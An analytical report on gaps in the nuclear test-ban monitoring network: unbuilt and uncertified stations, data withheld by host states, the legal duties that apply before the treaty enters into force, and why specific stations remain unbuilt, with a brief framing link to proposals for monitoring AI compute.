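# Gaps in nuclear test-ban monitoring: unbuilt stations, withheld data and what they suggest for AI compute monitoring

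## The monitoring network and the ways a station can be missing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including those for civilian purposes such as digging a canal. It opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996. To check compliance, its negotiators designed a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), and listed all 321 stations in the treaty, nearly all of them with coordinates and a responsible state. Thirty years later, most of those stations work. Others were never built, have been built but have not passed their acceptance tests, or passed years ago but later stopped sending data for periods ranging from a week to a decade. The reasons matter for the test ban and also for newer proposals to monitor technology across borders, such as the computing that trains AI systems, which would likewise need equipment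 inside states that may not want it there.

The treaty's secretariat in Vienna, which the press usually calls the CTBTO, explains in its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) that the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, in every environment. But any network of sensors has a smallest event it can detect.

The treaty is not yet in force and will become binding only 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text, and were then listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency as having power or research reactors. Thirty-five of them have ratified, and any one of the other nine can still keep the treaty out of force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports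 that China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, that India, North Korea and Pakistan have neither signed nor ratified, and that Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. A July 2026 fact sheet from CTBTO (2026) lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

In the meantime the signatories run the network provisionally. Their Preparatory Commission sets policy and approves the budget. Its Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), which had 340 staff in mid-2025, oversees the building and upkeep of the stations. Within the Secretariat, the International Data Centre (IDC) receives and analyses the stations' data, then sends the raw data and its own bulletins to every signatory. Since 1997 the Commission has had resources worth about $3.1 billion, four fifths of them for verification. The Secretariat cannot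 send inspectors until the treaty enters into force, which makes a missing sensor harder to make up for.

### What the stations record

Seismic stations record the waves that an explosion or earthquake sends through the ground, and are the main way to detect underground tests. The treaty's 50 primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, while its 120 auxiliary stations supply data when the IDC requests it, mostly to give more detail about an event the primary stations have already detected. The host of an auxiliary station pays to run and repair it.

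The 60 infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for people to hear, such as those from an explosion in the atmosphere. The 11 hydroacoustic stations cover the oceans. According to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026), six of them use underwater microphones (hydrophones) cabled to shore and five use seismometers on land. A typical hydrophone station has two groups of three hydrophones on opposite sides of an island, so it can lose half of its hydrophones and still send data.

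The 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them are also to have equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases, chiefly xenon, which can seep out of an underground test even when the particles stay trapped. Sixteen laboratories support the stations. Seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic stations can show that an explosion happened, and where and when, but radionuclide evidence is needed to show that it was nuclear.

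### From a line in the treaty to data in Vienna

The most recent station to go through the whole process is IS54, an infrasound station at Palmer Station, a United States research base on Anvers Island off the Antarctic Peninsula. (The letters in a station's code identify its technology, and the number is its place in the treaty's list.) Negotiators fixed IS54's coordinates in the 1990s, and it sent its first data to Vienna in March 2026.

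A station first needs its host state's consent. The treaty names a responsible state for all but a few stations, whose entries it leaves "to be determined". While the treaty is not in force, the Secretariat depends on the host's cooperation, and a host can stop the process at this stage by not answering. Hosts usually formalise their consent in a facility agreement, which gives the Commission privileges and immunities in the host country and exempts its equipment from taxes and customs duties. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that 50 of the 89 host states had signed such an agreement or arrangement by the end of 2025 and that 42 of these were in force. Côte d'Ivoire signed one in March 2026. An agreement helps, but a facility can evidently be certified without one. Thirty-nine hosts had not signed at the end of 2025, and only 30 stations and laboratories worldwide were then uncertified,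 so at least nine of those hosts must have had a certified facility.

The next step is a site survey. The treaty's coordinates are only a starting point, and the survey determines the exact location and technical design, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*, an overview of the network. The survey requires access to the land, which the host can refuse. The Secretariat then generally hires a contractor through an international tender to build the station. The host has a less visible form of control at this stage, because the equipment has to pass through its customs. The Secretariat processed 381 shipments in 2025, and its annual report describes swift clearance as essential to keeping stations running.

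At Palmer the host was willing, but there were physical obstacles. The operator, a team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, moved about eight tons of equipment by cargo ship, then crossed the Drake Passage in a 24-metre sailing boat. CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station* reports that the team carried batteries, vaults and sensors by hand over rock to four separate sites and fitted each with hoses that reduce wind noise. The installation took 20 days, after years of planning.

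The Secretariat calls a finished station "installed", which means only that testing can begin. To become "certified", the station must meet the technical specifications and send reliable data to the IDC. CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* gives this definition and lists PS21, a primary seismic station near Tehran, among the newly certified stations. The data must also carry authentication so that the IDC can detect tampering. *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, divides the process into an initial assessment, testing and evaluation, and certification itself. The Secretariat decides whether to certify a station, but it needs data sent over a link that the host can leave unconnected, so a host can keep a complete station uncertified indefinitely. IS54 spent about seven months between installation and certification, which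 the University of Alaska Fairbanks dates to 5 October 2026 in *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

After a primary seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic or radionuclide station is certified, the Secretariat supports its operator through a contract or similar arrangement. In 2025, 170 certified stations and noble-gas systems had one. Auxiliary seismic stations don't get this support. The Commission pays to authenticate and transmit their data, and the host pays for nearly everything else. A host can therefore lose an auxiliary station because it has too little money to run it, even if it never decided to close it.

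The last stage is transmission. Data travel from the station to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, cellular and land links, either directly or through a national data centre in the host country. Eight signatories manage their own part of this network. A government can stop the data at this stage without touching the station.

IS54 also shows that hosting stations has little to do with ratifying the treaty. The United States has not ratified it, yet it is responsible for 39 facilities, more than any other state, and IS54 was the last of them to be completed.

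### The count at the end of 2025

CTBTO's annual report gives the state of all 321 stations on 31 December 2025:

| Station type | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
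| Infrasound | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| All | 293 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 321 |

The certification of IS54 raises the total to 294 and leaves 27 stations uncertified, assuming that the Secretariat certified no others in 2026.

Progress has become very slow. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Global Overview* (2019) reported that 297 of 337 facilities, including laboratories, were certified in March 2019. By the end of 2025 that number had risen by only ten, to 307. At the same pace, the last 30 would take another twenty years. Even this may be optimistic, since the easy sites were completed first. Of the 28 stations missing at the end of 2025, 18 had no construction under way and no equipment in place.

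The radionuclide row makes the network look somewhat more complete than it is, because a station can be certified for particles while it still lacks noble-gas equipment. At the end of 2025, the Secretariat had certified only 26 of the 40 planned noble-gas systems.

### Gaps that the count leaves out

A station can be missing because it was never built, because it was built but not certified, because its host withholds its data, or because it has broken down. The table shows only the first two. The three right-hand columns of uncertified stations contain the 20 that have not been built, and the column before them contains the eight that have been built but not certified, seven of which are auxiliary seismic stations. The table does not show withheld data or breakdowns at stations the Secretariat has already certified.

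These categories do not always show whether a station is sending data. An uncertified station may be transmitting normally, as IS54 was from March 2026. Analysts can examine its data, but the Secretariat has not yet vouched for their quality and authenticity, which would weaken them as evidence in a dispute over a suspected test. An unbuilt station provides neither current data nor past records to compare with a new signal.

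Conversely, a certified station may send no data. A tsunami destroyed hydroacoustic station HA03, on Chile's Robinson Crusoe Island, in February 2010, and the station did not operate again until March 2014, according to the conference paper *Re-establishment of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA03, Robinson Crusoe Island, Chile*. That same month, a cable broke at HA08, on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and the hydrophones on the island's northern side went silent for twelve years. CTBTO (2017) nevertheless announced in June 2017 that the hydroacoustic network was complete, because the eleventh and last station had just been certified. That was true of certification, but the eleven stations did not provide full coverage together until 2026, after the repair described in CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

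Breakdowns of this kind are not a sign of bad faith. In 2025 the Secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were close to failing, and the host countries included Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand, none of which opposes the treaty. Much of the equipment is old. The Secretariat has kept major components in use for longer to delay the cost of replacing them, but it acknowledges in its annual report that it cannot go on running equipment past its useful life. Auxiliary stations are the most at risk, particularly in developing countries where the station does not belong to a larger seismic network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been paying to support auxiliary stations in such countries. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation in 2025.

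Withholding is harder to establish. In August 2019 four Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting in the days after an explosion during a rocket engine test in the country's far north, and at least one was sending data again by 20 August, as Reuters' *Some Russian radiation sensors back online* (2019) reported. The timing raised suspicion, but a government order and a communications fault would both stop data from reaching Vienna. Telling them apart depends on what the operator says, whether neighbouring stations also failed, and whether the missing data arrive later. A host country can also send data late, which preserves the record but prevents its use in the first days after an event.

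The Secretariat publishes a measure of data availability that captures both kinds of loss. It is roughly the share of the data due from a station that reaches the IDC. The 2024 figures in CTBTO's background document are averages over certified stations only, so stations that the Secretariat never certified do not lower them. The table below accounts for those stations by multiplying availability by the certified share of each network. Station counts are for the end of 2024, except the noble-gas count, which is from mid-2025.

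| Network | Planned | Certified | Availability of certified stations, 2024 | Rough share of the full network delivering data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.82% | 79% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.14% | 77% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.52% | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 53 | 97.54% | 86% |
| Radionuclide, particles | 80 | 73 | 95.53% | 87% |
| Radionuclide, noble gas | 40 | 26 | 87.32% | 57% |

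The last column is crude because it assumes that the published averages weight each station equally, and it treats all stations as interchangeable, although a seismic station near a test site is far more useful than one an ocean away. It is still a better guide to the working network than the familiar claim that the system is over 90% complete. For the primary seismic stations, an availability of 87.82% is equivalent to five and a half certified stations sending no data all year, on top of the five that had no certificate. The unbuilt and uncertified stations, which get most of the attention, made up slightly less than half of the shortfall.

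This performance is well below the requirement, which the University of Alaska Fairbanks gives as 98% of the time online. If all 45 certified primary stations had met it, their combined downtime would have been equivalent to losing less than one station. Infrasound stations very nearly met the requirement, so it is realistic.

The communication links to Vienna explain little of the loss. Their availability in 2025 was 96.6%, against a target of 99.5%, but it was 99.60% excluding sites with long power cuts or maintenance work. Most of the loss therefore arises at the stations or with the people who control them, and the averages cannot show which. Availability for the primary network would be about 88% if every station lost six weeks to repairs, or if five hosts cut their stations off for the whole year and the other forty stations ran almost without fault.

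## Why a host state may stop its data before the treaty is in force

A host that disconnects a certified station today does not break the CTBT. The treaty's monitoring duties fall on "States Parties", and in treaty law a party is a state for which the treaty is in force. The CTBT has no parties yet, only signatories, most of which have also ratified. Any duty a host now has to send data to Vienna must therefore come from the 1996 resolution that set up the Preparatory Commission, the host's own facility agreement, or the general law on signed treaties that are not yet in force. Of these, only a facility agreement clearly creates such a duty, and 47 of the 89 hosts had none in force at the end of 2025.

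### What hosts will owe after entry into force

Under Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022), each party undertakes to set up the facilities it needs to take part in verification and to provide data from its IMS stations. Hosts will own and operate the stations under the Secretariat's authority. Part I of the treaty's Protocol requires primary seismic stations to send data continuously and auxiliary ones to supply it on request. The radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound networks must provide data under agreed procedures. A host must also let the Secretariat in to check equipment and communication links.

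The Commission set numerical requirements for these duties in 1997. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, list the minimum requirements for a seismic station, which include delivering more than 98% of its data, and more than 97% on time, with a delay of under five minutes. The 98% requirement allows about seven days of lost data a year. The station or the national data centre must also be able to store more than seven days of data, so a short break in communications should delay the data without losing them. These figures are not yet treaty law, because the treaty leaves the technical requirements to operational manuals that the first conference of the parties has yet to adopt.

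Even after the treaty enters into force, a reluctant host will have a legal argument for stopping its data. Parties keep the right to protect sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty, and the ban on interfering with the verification system is subject to that right. A government could cite that right when closing a station near a military base. It would then have to explain what a seismometer or an air filter had revealed about the base, and why it had accepted the site.

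For now, a host state needs no such argument to stop its data. All these duties start when the treaty enters into force, and no clause makes any of them apply earlier. A state that has ratified the treaty has agreed to provide data only from the day it enters into force.

### What the 1996 resolution requires

The resolution that the signatories adopted on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, is the legal basis for running a worldwide monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force. It instructs the Commission to supervise and coordinate the development and testing of the IMS and the IDC, and their "provisional operation as necessary" until they are formally commissioned. It also allows the Commission to spend the signatories' money on this work.

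The instructions about data, however, are all for the Commission. No sentence in the resolution requires a signatory to build a station, keep it running or send data from it. The resolution does require every signatory to pay a share of the costs, and one that is more than 365 days late normally loses its vote. In the preamble, the signatories record their decision to take "all necessary measures" to establish the future organisation quickly and effectively. A lawyer could use this as evidence that they meant to cooperate, but it is not a promise to send data from a particular station. An appendix lists developing "a formal basis for the provisional operation" of the network among the Commission's likely tasks, so the drafters evidently did not think that the resolution alone had supplied one.

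An analyst who had worked with the CTBTO drew the same conclusion about China in 2013, when Beijing agreed to start sending data from its stations. The analyst told *Science* that China, like other signatories, "has no legal obligation to provide data to anybody". South China Morning Post's *Beijing to share blast detection data with Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* repeated the remark, and Physics Today's *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing* (2013) summarised the report. The analyst was probably right about China, because it had no facility agreement and still has none. But the claim is too broad to cover all signatories, because some have promised their data in writing.

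### What a facility agreement adds

The resolution gives the Commission the legal capacity to make its own agreements, including facility agreements, which can bind a host now, whether or not the treaty enters into force. The Commission publishes a template for them, CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2022). Under its central data clause, Article 14(iv), the host government "shall transmit data" from each of its stations to the IDC. The host must also maintain and protect the stations and answer the Commission's enquiries. Under Article 14(viii), it "shall notify the Commission when a problem occurs", describe the problem and estimate the repair time.

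A host that signed these terms and then cut its data for political reasons would breach the agreement. If it blamed a fault that did not exist, it would also breach the notification clause.

The signed texts can differ from the template, which has bracketed alternative wordings for the host and the Commission to choose between. At least one follows the template closely in form. The agreement that the Philippines signed in April 2003, listed in a treaty-series volume from the United Nations (2019), has the template's title with the country's name filled in.

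The template gives a host several ways to avoid sending data. Transmitting data is one of the "post-certification activities", which begin only after the Commission has certified the station and adopted a budget for it, so a host that never lets its station be certified never has to transmit. The host must run the station "provisionally", and only "as necessary", but the template doesn't define what is necessary. The host must estimate how long a repair will take but has no deadline for finishing it. The Commission can visit the station to check a reported fault, but it must follow procedures worked out with the host, and the host may reject individual members of the visiting team.

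Enforcement is weaker still. The two sides must first consult. If that fails, Article 19 says "either Party may raise the issue with the Commission for its advice and assistance". The Commission is a party to the dispute and can only give advice. The template provides for no arbitrator, court or penalty. But it also has no exit clause. The agreement stays in force until a new one replaces it after the treaty takes effect, so a host that wanted to leave would need the Commission's consent or an argument from general treaty law.

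The larger problem is that roughly 45% of IMS facilities are in states with no facility agreement in force. According to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, the 42 states with one in force host about 55% of all facilities, and those that have signed without completing the process host another 6%. China, Iran and the United States have not signed one, and neither have Germany, Japan, Sweden or Switzerland. Whether a host has an agreement is a poor guide to how it behaves. The United States has completed all 39 of its facilities without one. Russia's has been in force since 27 December 2006, yet in 2019, when some of its stations stopped transmitting data, Russia described data sharing as voluntary. That was correct about the treaty, but wrong about Russia's agreement if the agreement contains the template's clause on transmission.

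### Would withholding data defeat the treaty's purpose?

The strongest argument that a host without a facility agreement must keep sending data rests on Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Even before a treaty takes effect, the article bars a state that has signed it from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but many lawyers regard this rule as customary law that binds all states.

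A host state that cuts off its data breaches Article 18 only if it is still under this interim duty, effective verification is part of the CTBT's object and purpose, and the cut does enough damage to defeat that object and purpose.

The treaty's text gives good support for counting verification as part of its object and purpose. The preamble calls for a test ban that is "universal and internationally and effectively verifiable", and Article IV requires the verification system to be able to do its job when the treaty enters into force. Article XV also prohibits reservations to the Protocol that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Since the Protocol is almost entirely about monitoring and inspection, the drafters must have thought that a state could damage the treaty's purpose by opting out of parts of them. The best evidence against this reading is in Article V, which links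 damage to the object and purpose with breaches of the "basic obligations", which are the Article I obligations not to carry out, or help with, a nuclear explosion. On balance the first reading seems better, because these states negotiated a test ban that could be checked.

In most cases the argument fails because stopping the data would not "defeat" the treaty's purpose. The host would have at least 180 days' warning of entry into force, and if it reconnected the station in that time, the treaty would begin with the station it requires. The drafters also expected outages. Article IV provides for temporary arrangements, a year at a time, when a station breaks down or coverage falls for some other reason, so they can hardly have thought that losing one station's data would ruin the treaty. The data lost in the meantime may never be recovered, and analysts lose a record of normal background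 signals to compare with a later event. That does real harm, but the treaty could still achieve its purpose. A nuclear test before entry into force would much more clearly defeat that purpose, because the treaty exists to stop such tests and no state can undo one.

Some kinds of withholding would come closer to breaching Article 18. A host might demolish a station and build over the site, or several hosts in one region might announce that they would never send data again. Either could leave the network unable to meet its requirements when the treaty took effect. A host might also cut off its data to hide a test, but the test would then be the more serious breach, and the cut would mainly be evidence of bad faith. Article 18 leaves open whether the state must intend the damage, which matters when a government claims that it was only protecting a military secret.

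The rule is also poorly suited to unbuilt stations, the gaps that would take longest to repair. It covers acts, such as cutting off a working station, but a host that never answers the Secretariat's letters has arguably not acted. A missing station could hardly be built in 180 days, since the one at Palmer took about seven months just to get from installation to certification.

A state's duty under Article 18 also depends on how far it has gone towards joining:

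- A state that has signed but not ratified, such as China, Iran or the United States, remains under the duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Russia is in this position too, because it withdrew its ratification but not its signature.
- A state that has ratified is under the duty while it waits for entry into force, provided that this "is not unduly delayed". After thirty years, it could argue that the delay has released it. The odd result is that a state which has fully accepted the treaty may have a better excuse than one which has only signed.
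- A state that has never signed, such as India, North Korea or Pakistan, has no interim duty. The treaty lists an infrasound station in Pakistan, but a place on the list cannot bind a government that has not agreed to it.

### The early start that the drafters left out

States that want a treaty's rules to apply early can use Article 25 of the Vienna Convention instead of relying on Article 18. Article 25 allows them to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, for example, let a state declare when signing or ratifying that it would apply two of the main articles before the treaty took effect. The CTBT's drafters did not include a similar clause, which could have bound willing hosts to provide data from 1996 onwards.

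The 1996 resolution describes provisional operation, in which the Commission runs the network before the treaty is in force. This differs from provisional application, under which the states' own duties under Article IV would already have begun. The resolution contains no undertaking by the signatories to apply Article IV early, although their joint adoption of it could be read as an agreement "in some other manner" to do so. It also instructs the Secretariat to negotiate separate agreements with the hosts, which there would be little reason to do if the hosts were already bound.

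A group of willing states could still agree to apply Article IV provisionally among themselves. This would add little for hosts that already have a facility agreement, and the hosts most likely to stop sending data could decline to join. The agreement also would not bind a state that changed its mind, because under Article 25 a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty.

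### What other states can do about a silent station

Once the treaty is in force, a party worried about possible non-compliance with the test ban will be able to ask another party for an explanation, due within 48 hours, and to take the matter to the Executive Council, a body of 51 parties. If a host withholds its data after the Council or the full conference has asked it to correct the problem, the conference can suspend its rights under the treaty. The conference can also bring the case to the United Nations, as can the Council if the case is urgent. These powers are modest, since the conference can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, only for breaches of the basic obligations, and it cannot expel anyone.

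The treaty's strongest tool is the on-site inspection. Even once the treaty is in force, an inspection's sole purpose will be to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and to gather facts that might help identify who was responsible, so it will not be a remedy for missing data as such. A state must base its request for an inspection on IMS data, on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence sources), or on both. The Council then has 96 hours to decide, and approval requires at least 30 members' votes. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could stay for up to 130 days if the Council extended their mandate.

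None of these procedures is available now. There is no Executive Council to vote, no state has a duty to admit inspectors, and CTBTO's 2025 background document confirms that an inspection can take place only after the treaty enters into force. A government that suspects a test can ask for a visit, but the other government can refuse. Remote measurements may therefore be all the evidence that outsiders ever get, so losing a station's data matters more than it would under a working treaty, when inspectors could follow up an ambiguous signal on the ground.

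In practice the Commission relies on persuasion. Lassina Zerbo, then its head, visited China in August 2013, days after taking office, and data from key Chinese stations began to arrive on 1 January 2014. He then publicly encouraged other countries with "unresolved issues" over their stations to follow China's example, according to *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014) by the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD). The Commission can also offer host states benefits. Its own announcement, CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data*, suggested that the flow of data would help China with disaster mitigation and scientific research.

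Funding gives the Commission a little more influence. Under Article IV, the future organisation will pay for primary seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations only to the extent that their hosts have agreed to provide data, and the Commission's funding follows the same rules. The Commission could therefore stop paying for a station that sends no data. But a rich host would barely miss the money, the host of an auxiliary station already pays most of its costs, and a station that isn't maintained is harder to restart later.

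The Commission has no comparable power to take away the vote or data access of a signatory that stops sending data. Under the resolution, a signatory can lose its vote for not paying its dues but not for failing to send data. The resolution also gives the Commission no power to cut a host off from the data that the IDC distributes.

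## Stations allotted to states that have not accepted them

CTBTO's annual report counted 18 unbuilt stations at the end of 2025, with 13 not started and five under contract negotiation. Artur Frantz, Abdul Moiz Khan and Ashika Prasad name 21 planned facilities in *Opportunities and Obstacles in Hosting IMS Stations*, a 2026 fellowship paper that CTBTO published but that gives their own views. Two of the 21 are laboratories, and one is IS54, the Antarctic station that the United States has since completed. The other 18 match the annual report's totals for every type: four primary seismic stations, three auxiliary seismic, four infrasound and seven radionuclide.

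The annual report lists no auxiliary or infrasound station as under negotiation, so none of those seven had been started. PS20 and RN35 have no host to negotiate with, so presumably they had not been started either. Of the remaining nine, one primary seismic station and four radionuclide stations were under negotiation, but the published figures do not show which ones, so the table marks all nine as "unclear".

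| Host on the treaty list | Unbuilt stations | Stage at the end of 2025 | One of the nine states keeping the treaty out of force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be determined | PS20, AS39, RN35, IS28 | Not started | No host now; India was the intended one |
| Pakistan | PS29, IS38 | IS38 not started, PS29 unclear | Yes |
| Egypt | PS16, AS29 | AS29 not started, PS16 unclear | Yes |
| Iran | RN36, IS29 | IS29 not started, RN36 unclear | Yes |
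| Central African Republic | PS11, IS12 | IS12 not started, PS11 unclear | No |
| Nepal | AS68 | Not started | No |
| Brazil | RN12 | Unclear | No |
| Ethiopia | RN25 | Unclear | No |
| Libya | RN41 | Unclear | No |
| South Africa | RN62 | Unclear | No |
| United Kingdom | RN69 | Unclear | No |

The CTBTO fellowship paper gives no reason for any individual gap, but it reports a CTBTO official's explanation of why states hesitate to sign facility agreements. Some governments fear that the sensors will reveal military movements, or that others will use the data for intelligence. Some doubt that the data will stay confidential, and some lack money or trained staff. In other cases the obstacle is domestic politics. The same obstacles could stop a government from accepting a station in the first place, but which ones apply to a particular host has to be inferred from its behavior.

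### The four entries without a host

The treaty's list gives the host and location of PS20, AS39, RN35 and IS28 only as "to be determined". The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Protocol*, a commentary on the list, explains that PS20 and AS39 were originally meant for India. India then asked for all monitoring stations on its territory to be removed. The negotiators deleted the details but kept the numbered lines, so the treaty still provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations.

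The commentary refers readers to the same explanation for the blank infrasound entry and does not mention RN35. The order of the list suggests that RN35 was India's too, because each table is alphabetical by host state. PS20, RN35 and IS28 each come directly before a station in Iran, and AS39 comes directly before one in Indonesia, so India would fit in all four places.

The commentary does not give India's reason either. But India could have asked for a different site if it had disliked a particular one. Instead it wanted every station gone, so it probably objected to the treaty itself. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, India would negotiate with the five recognised nuclear powers only on the basis of its own proposed text. France, Britain and the United States refused to name curbs on nuclear weapon development as an aim of the treaty. They would accept a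 preamble that described such curbs as a consequence of it, but would not discuss strengthening the preamble further unless India committed to signing. Frantz and colleagues likewise attribute India's continuing refusal to reservations about the treaty as a whole. If that is right, no change to the equipment or to the handling of the data would have kept the stations in India.

The signatories dealt with the blank entries on 19 November 1996, at the meeting that set up the Preparatory Commission. According to the Federation of American Scientists, statements at the meeting made clear that the Commission would decide the location and type of these stations, "whether they are in India or elsewhere". It could do so without using the treaty's procedure for technical changes. India could therefore still take the stations back, or the Commission could give them to another country, but neither has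 happened in the thirty years since.

### Pakistan

Pakistan has not signed the treaty either, but the list still assigns it a primary seismic station, PS29, and an infrasound station, IS38.

In *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the country voted for the treaty at the United Nations in 1996 and supports its objectives. The ministry adds that Pakistan observes a unilateral moratorium on testing and will not be the first in South Asia to resume. Pakistan is also an accredited observer at the Preparatory Commission, so its diplomats can attend meetings but not take part in decisions. According to the CTBTO fellowship paper, a state that has not signed can qualify for this status if the treaty designates it as a host. Pakistan therefore already gets some benefit from being allotted two stations, although neither has been built.

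CTBTO and Pakistan have been in contact about the two stations. In May 2018 a team from Vienna met senior officials of the foreign ministry's arms control division, and CTBTO called these the first such official meetings held in Pakistan. Its account of the visit said Pakistan's engagement had created a favourable setting for the stations "to be hosted by Pakistan in accordance with the Treaty". That is the Secretariat's statement, not a Pakistani promise to host them. Seven and a half years later IS38 had not been started, and PS29 had at most reached contract negotiations.

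Pakistan would not have to sign the treaty to build its allotted stations. The Commission has no automatic legal standing in a non-signatory state, but it can conclude a facility agreement with one if that state's law allows it.

Saudi Arabia is the only other non-signatory that the treaty designates as a host, and its case suggests that such an arrangement can work. Its primary seismic station, PS38, is not on the list of the four stations that remain unbuilt. If the list is right, PS38 had at least been installed by the end of 2025, even though the treaty gave no coordinates for it.

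Pakistan is more likely holding back because of India. It has proposed a joint moratorium on testing with India, which suggests that it wants any restraint to be mutual. If it accepted the stations now, it would be allowing monitoring that India has refused. That would explain why Pakistan has supported the treaty's aims and sent diplomats to Vienna for years without providing a site.

### Egypt, Israel and North Korea

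Egypt has signed the treaty without ratifying it, and neither of its stations has been built. Failure to ratify cannot by itself explain this, because Israel has also signed without ratifying and has three certified facilities. China, Iran, Russia and the United States have certified facilities too.

Cost could explain why Egypt has not accepted AS29, an auxiliary station that it would have to run largely at its own expense. Cost is a weaker explanation for PS16, because the Commission supports primary stations. PS16 may be the one primary station that was under negotiation at the end of 2025, in which case Egypt is moving slowly towards hosting it. If PS16 had not been started by then, a political objection is more likely. The public record does not establish which explanation is correct.

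North Korea has not signed the treaty, and the only non-signatories designated to host stations are Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, so the treaty cannot have allotted North Korea any. Stations in other countries have had to monitor its tests, and CTBTO credits the network with detecting all the declared ones.

### Delay without refusal

Eight of the 18 unbuilt stations belong to seven countries that are not holding up the treaty, and most of these stations seem to be delayed for practical reasons. Brazil already has another radionuclide station, RN11, and the Secretariat revalidated its noble-gas system in 2025 after changes to the system. South Africa and the United Kingdom each have a radionuclide laboratory that the Secretariat assessed that year. Governments that take part in this way are unlikely to object in principle to another air sampler.

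Six of the unbuilt radionuclide stations have a host, and four of those six were under negotiation at the end of 2025. Only one of the six, RN36 in Iran, belongs to a state that has not ratified the treaty, so at least three of the negotiations must have been with states that have ratified it (Brazil, Ethiopia, Libya, South Africa or the United Kingdom).

Ratifying the treaty does not guarantee that a state's stations will be built. The Central African Republic ratified it in May 2010, but neither of its stations exists, probably in large part because the country has since been through a civil war. Libya has also had a civil war in that time. A contractor needs safe access to survey the site and build the station, which then needs power, staff and spare parts for decades.

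The Commission is also poorly placed to speed things up by spending more. In late 2025 it adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase, even for inflation, while many of its existing stations need new equipment. A new station in a difficult place therefore has to compete for funds with repairs to working stations.

Some long delays of this kind have ended. The French hydroacoustic station HA04, in the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, was installed in December 2016 after what CTBTO described as nearly 20 years of challenges. Russia's last station, an auxiliary seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk on the Pacific coast, was also installed after technical problems were overcome, according to CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*.

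IS54 is the clearest case, because the United States completed it without changing its policy on the treaty. It plainly had no objection to monitoring at Palmer Station, which also has a radionuclide station, RN73, and an auxiliary seismic station, AS106 (CTBTO, April 2026). The obstacles were the practical difficulties of working in Antarctica.

Côte d'Ivoire ratified the treaty on 11 March 2003 (CTBTO, *Côte d'Ivoire Ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2003) and was due to host a primary seismic station, PS15, and an infrasound station, IS17, both at Dimbokro. It signed a facility agreement for them 23 years later, on 19 March 2026. By then both stations were operating and, according to CTBTO (2026), already sending data to Vienna. The lack of an agreement was therefore a poor guide to Côte d'Ivoire's attitude during those two decades.

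A host's record with other stations is better evidence of its intentions than the length of a delay. By that measure, India's refusal is plainly political, and Pakistan's inaction probably is. Iran has allowed at least one other station to be certified, so its two missing stations do not amount to a general refusal to host. The measure can mislead, because a government can hide private doubts for years behind practical problems, such as failing to find a site or clear a shipment.

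### Why the stations cannot simply move next door

The treaty makes it difficult to move a station to a neighbouring country when its named host will not build it. Under Article IV, a change of host or location counts as an administrative or technical matter, so it does not need a full amendment, but the states directly affected must agree. Moving PS29 out of Pakistan would therefore seem to need Pakistan's consent as well as the new host's. The change would then go through the procedure in Article VII. If the Executive Council recommended it and a single party objected within 90 days, the full conference would decide.

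Neither body will exist until the treaty is in force. In the meantime, the Commission has been able to deal with corrections much smaller than reassigning a station from one state to another. The UN's *Refinements to IMS stations coordinates and codes* (1999), prepared for the Commission's technical working group, is a seven-page table of stations whose listed positions or codes needed adjusting.

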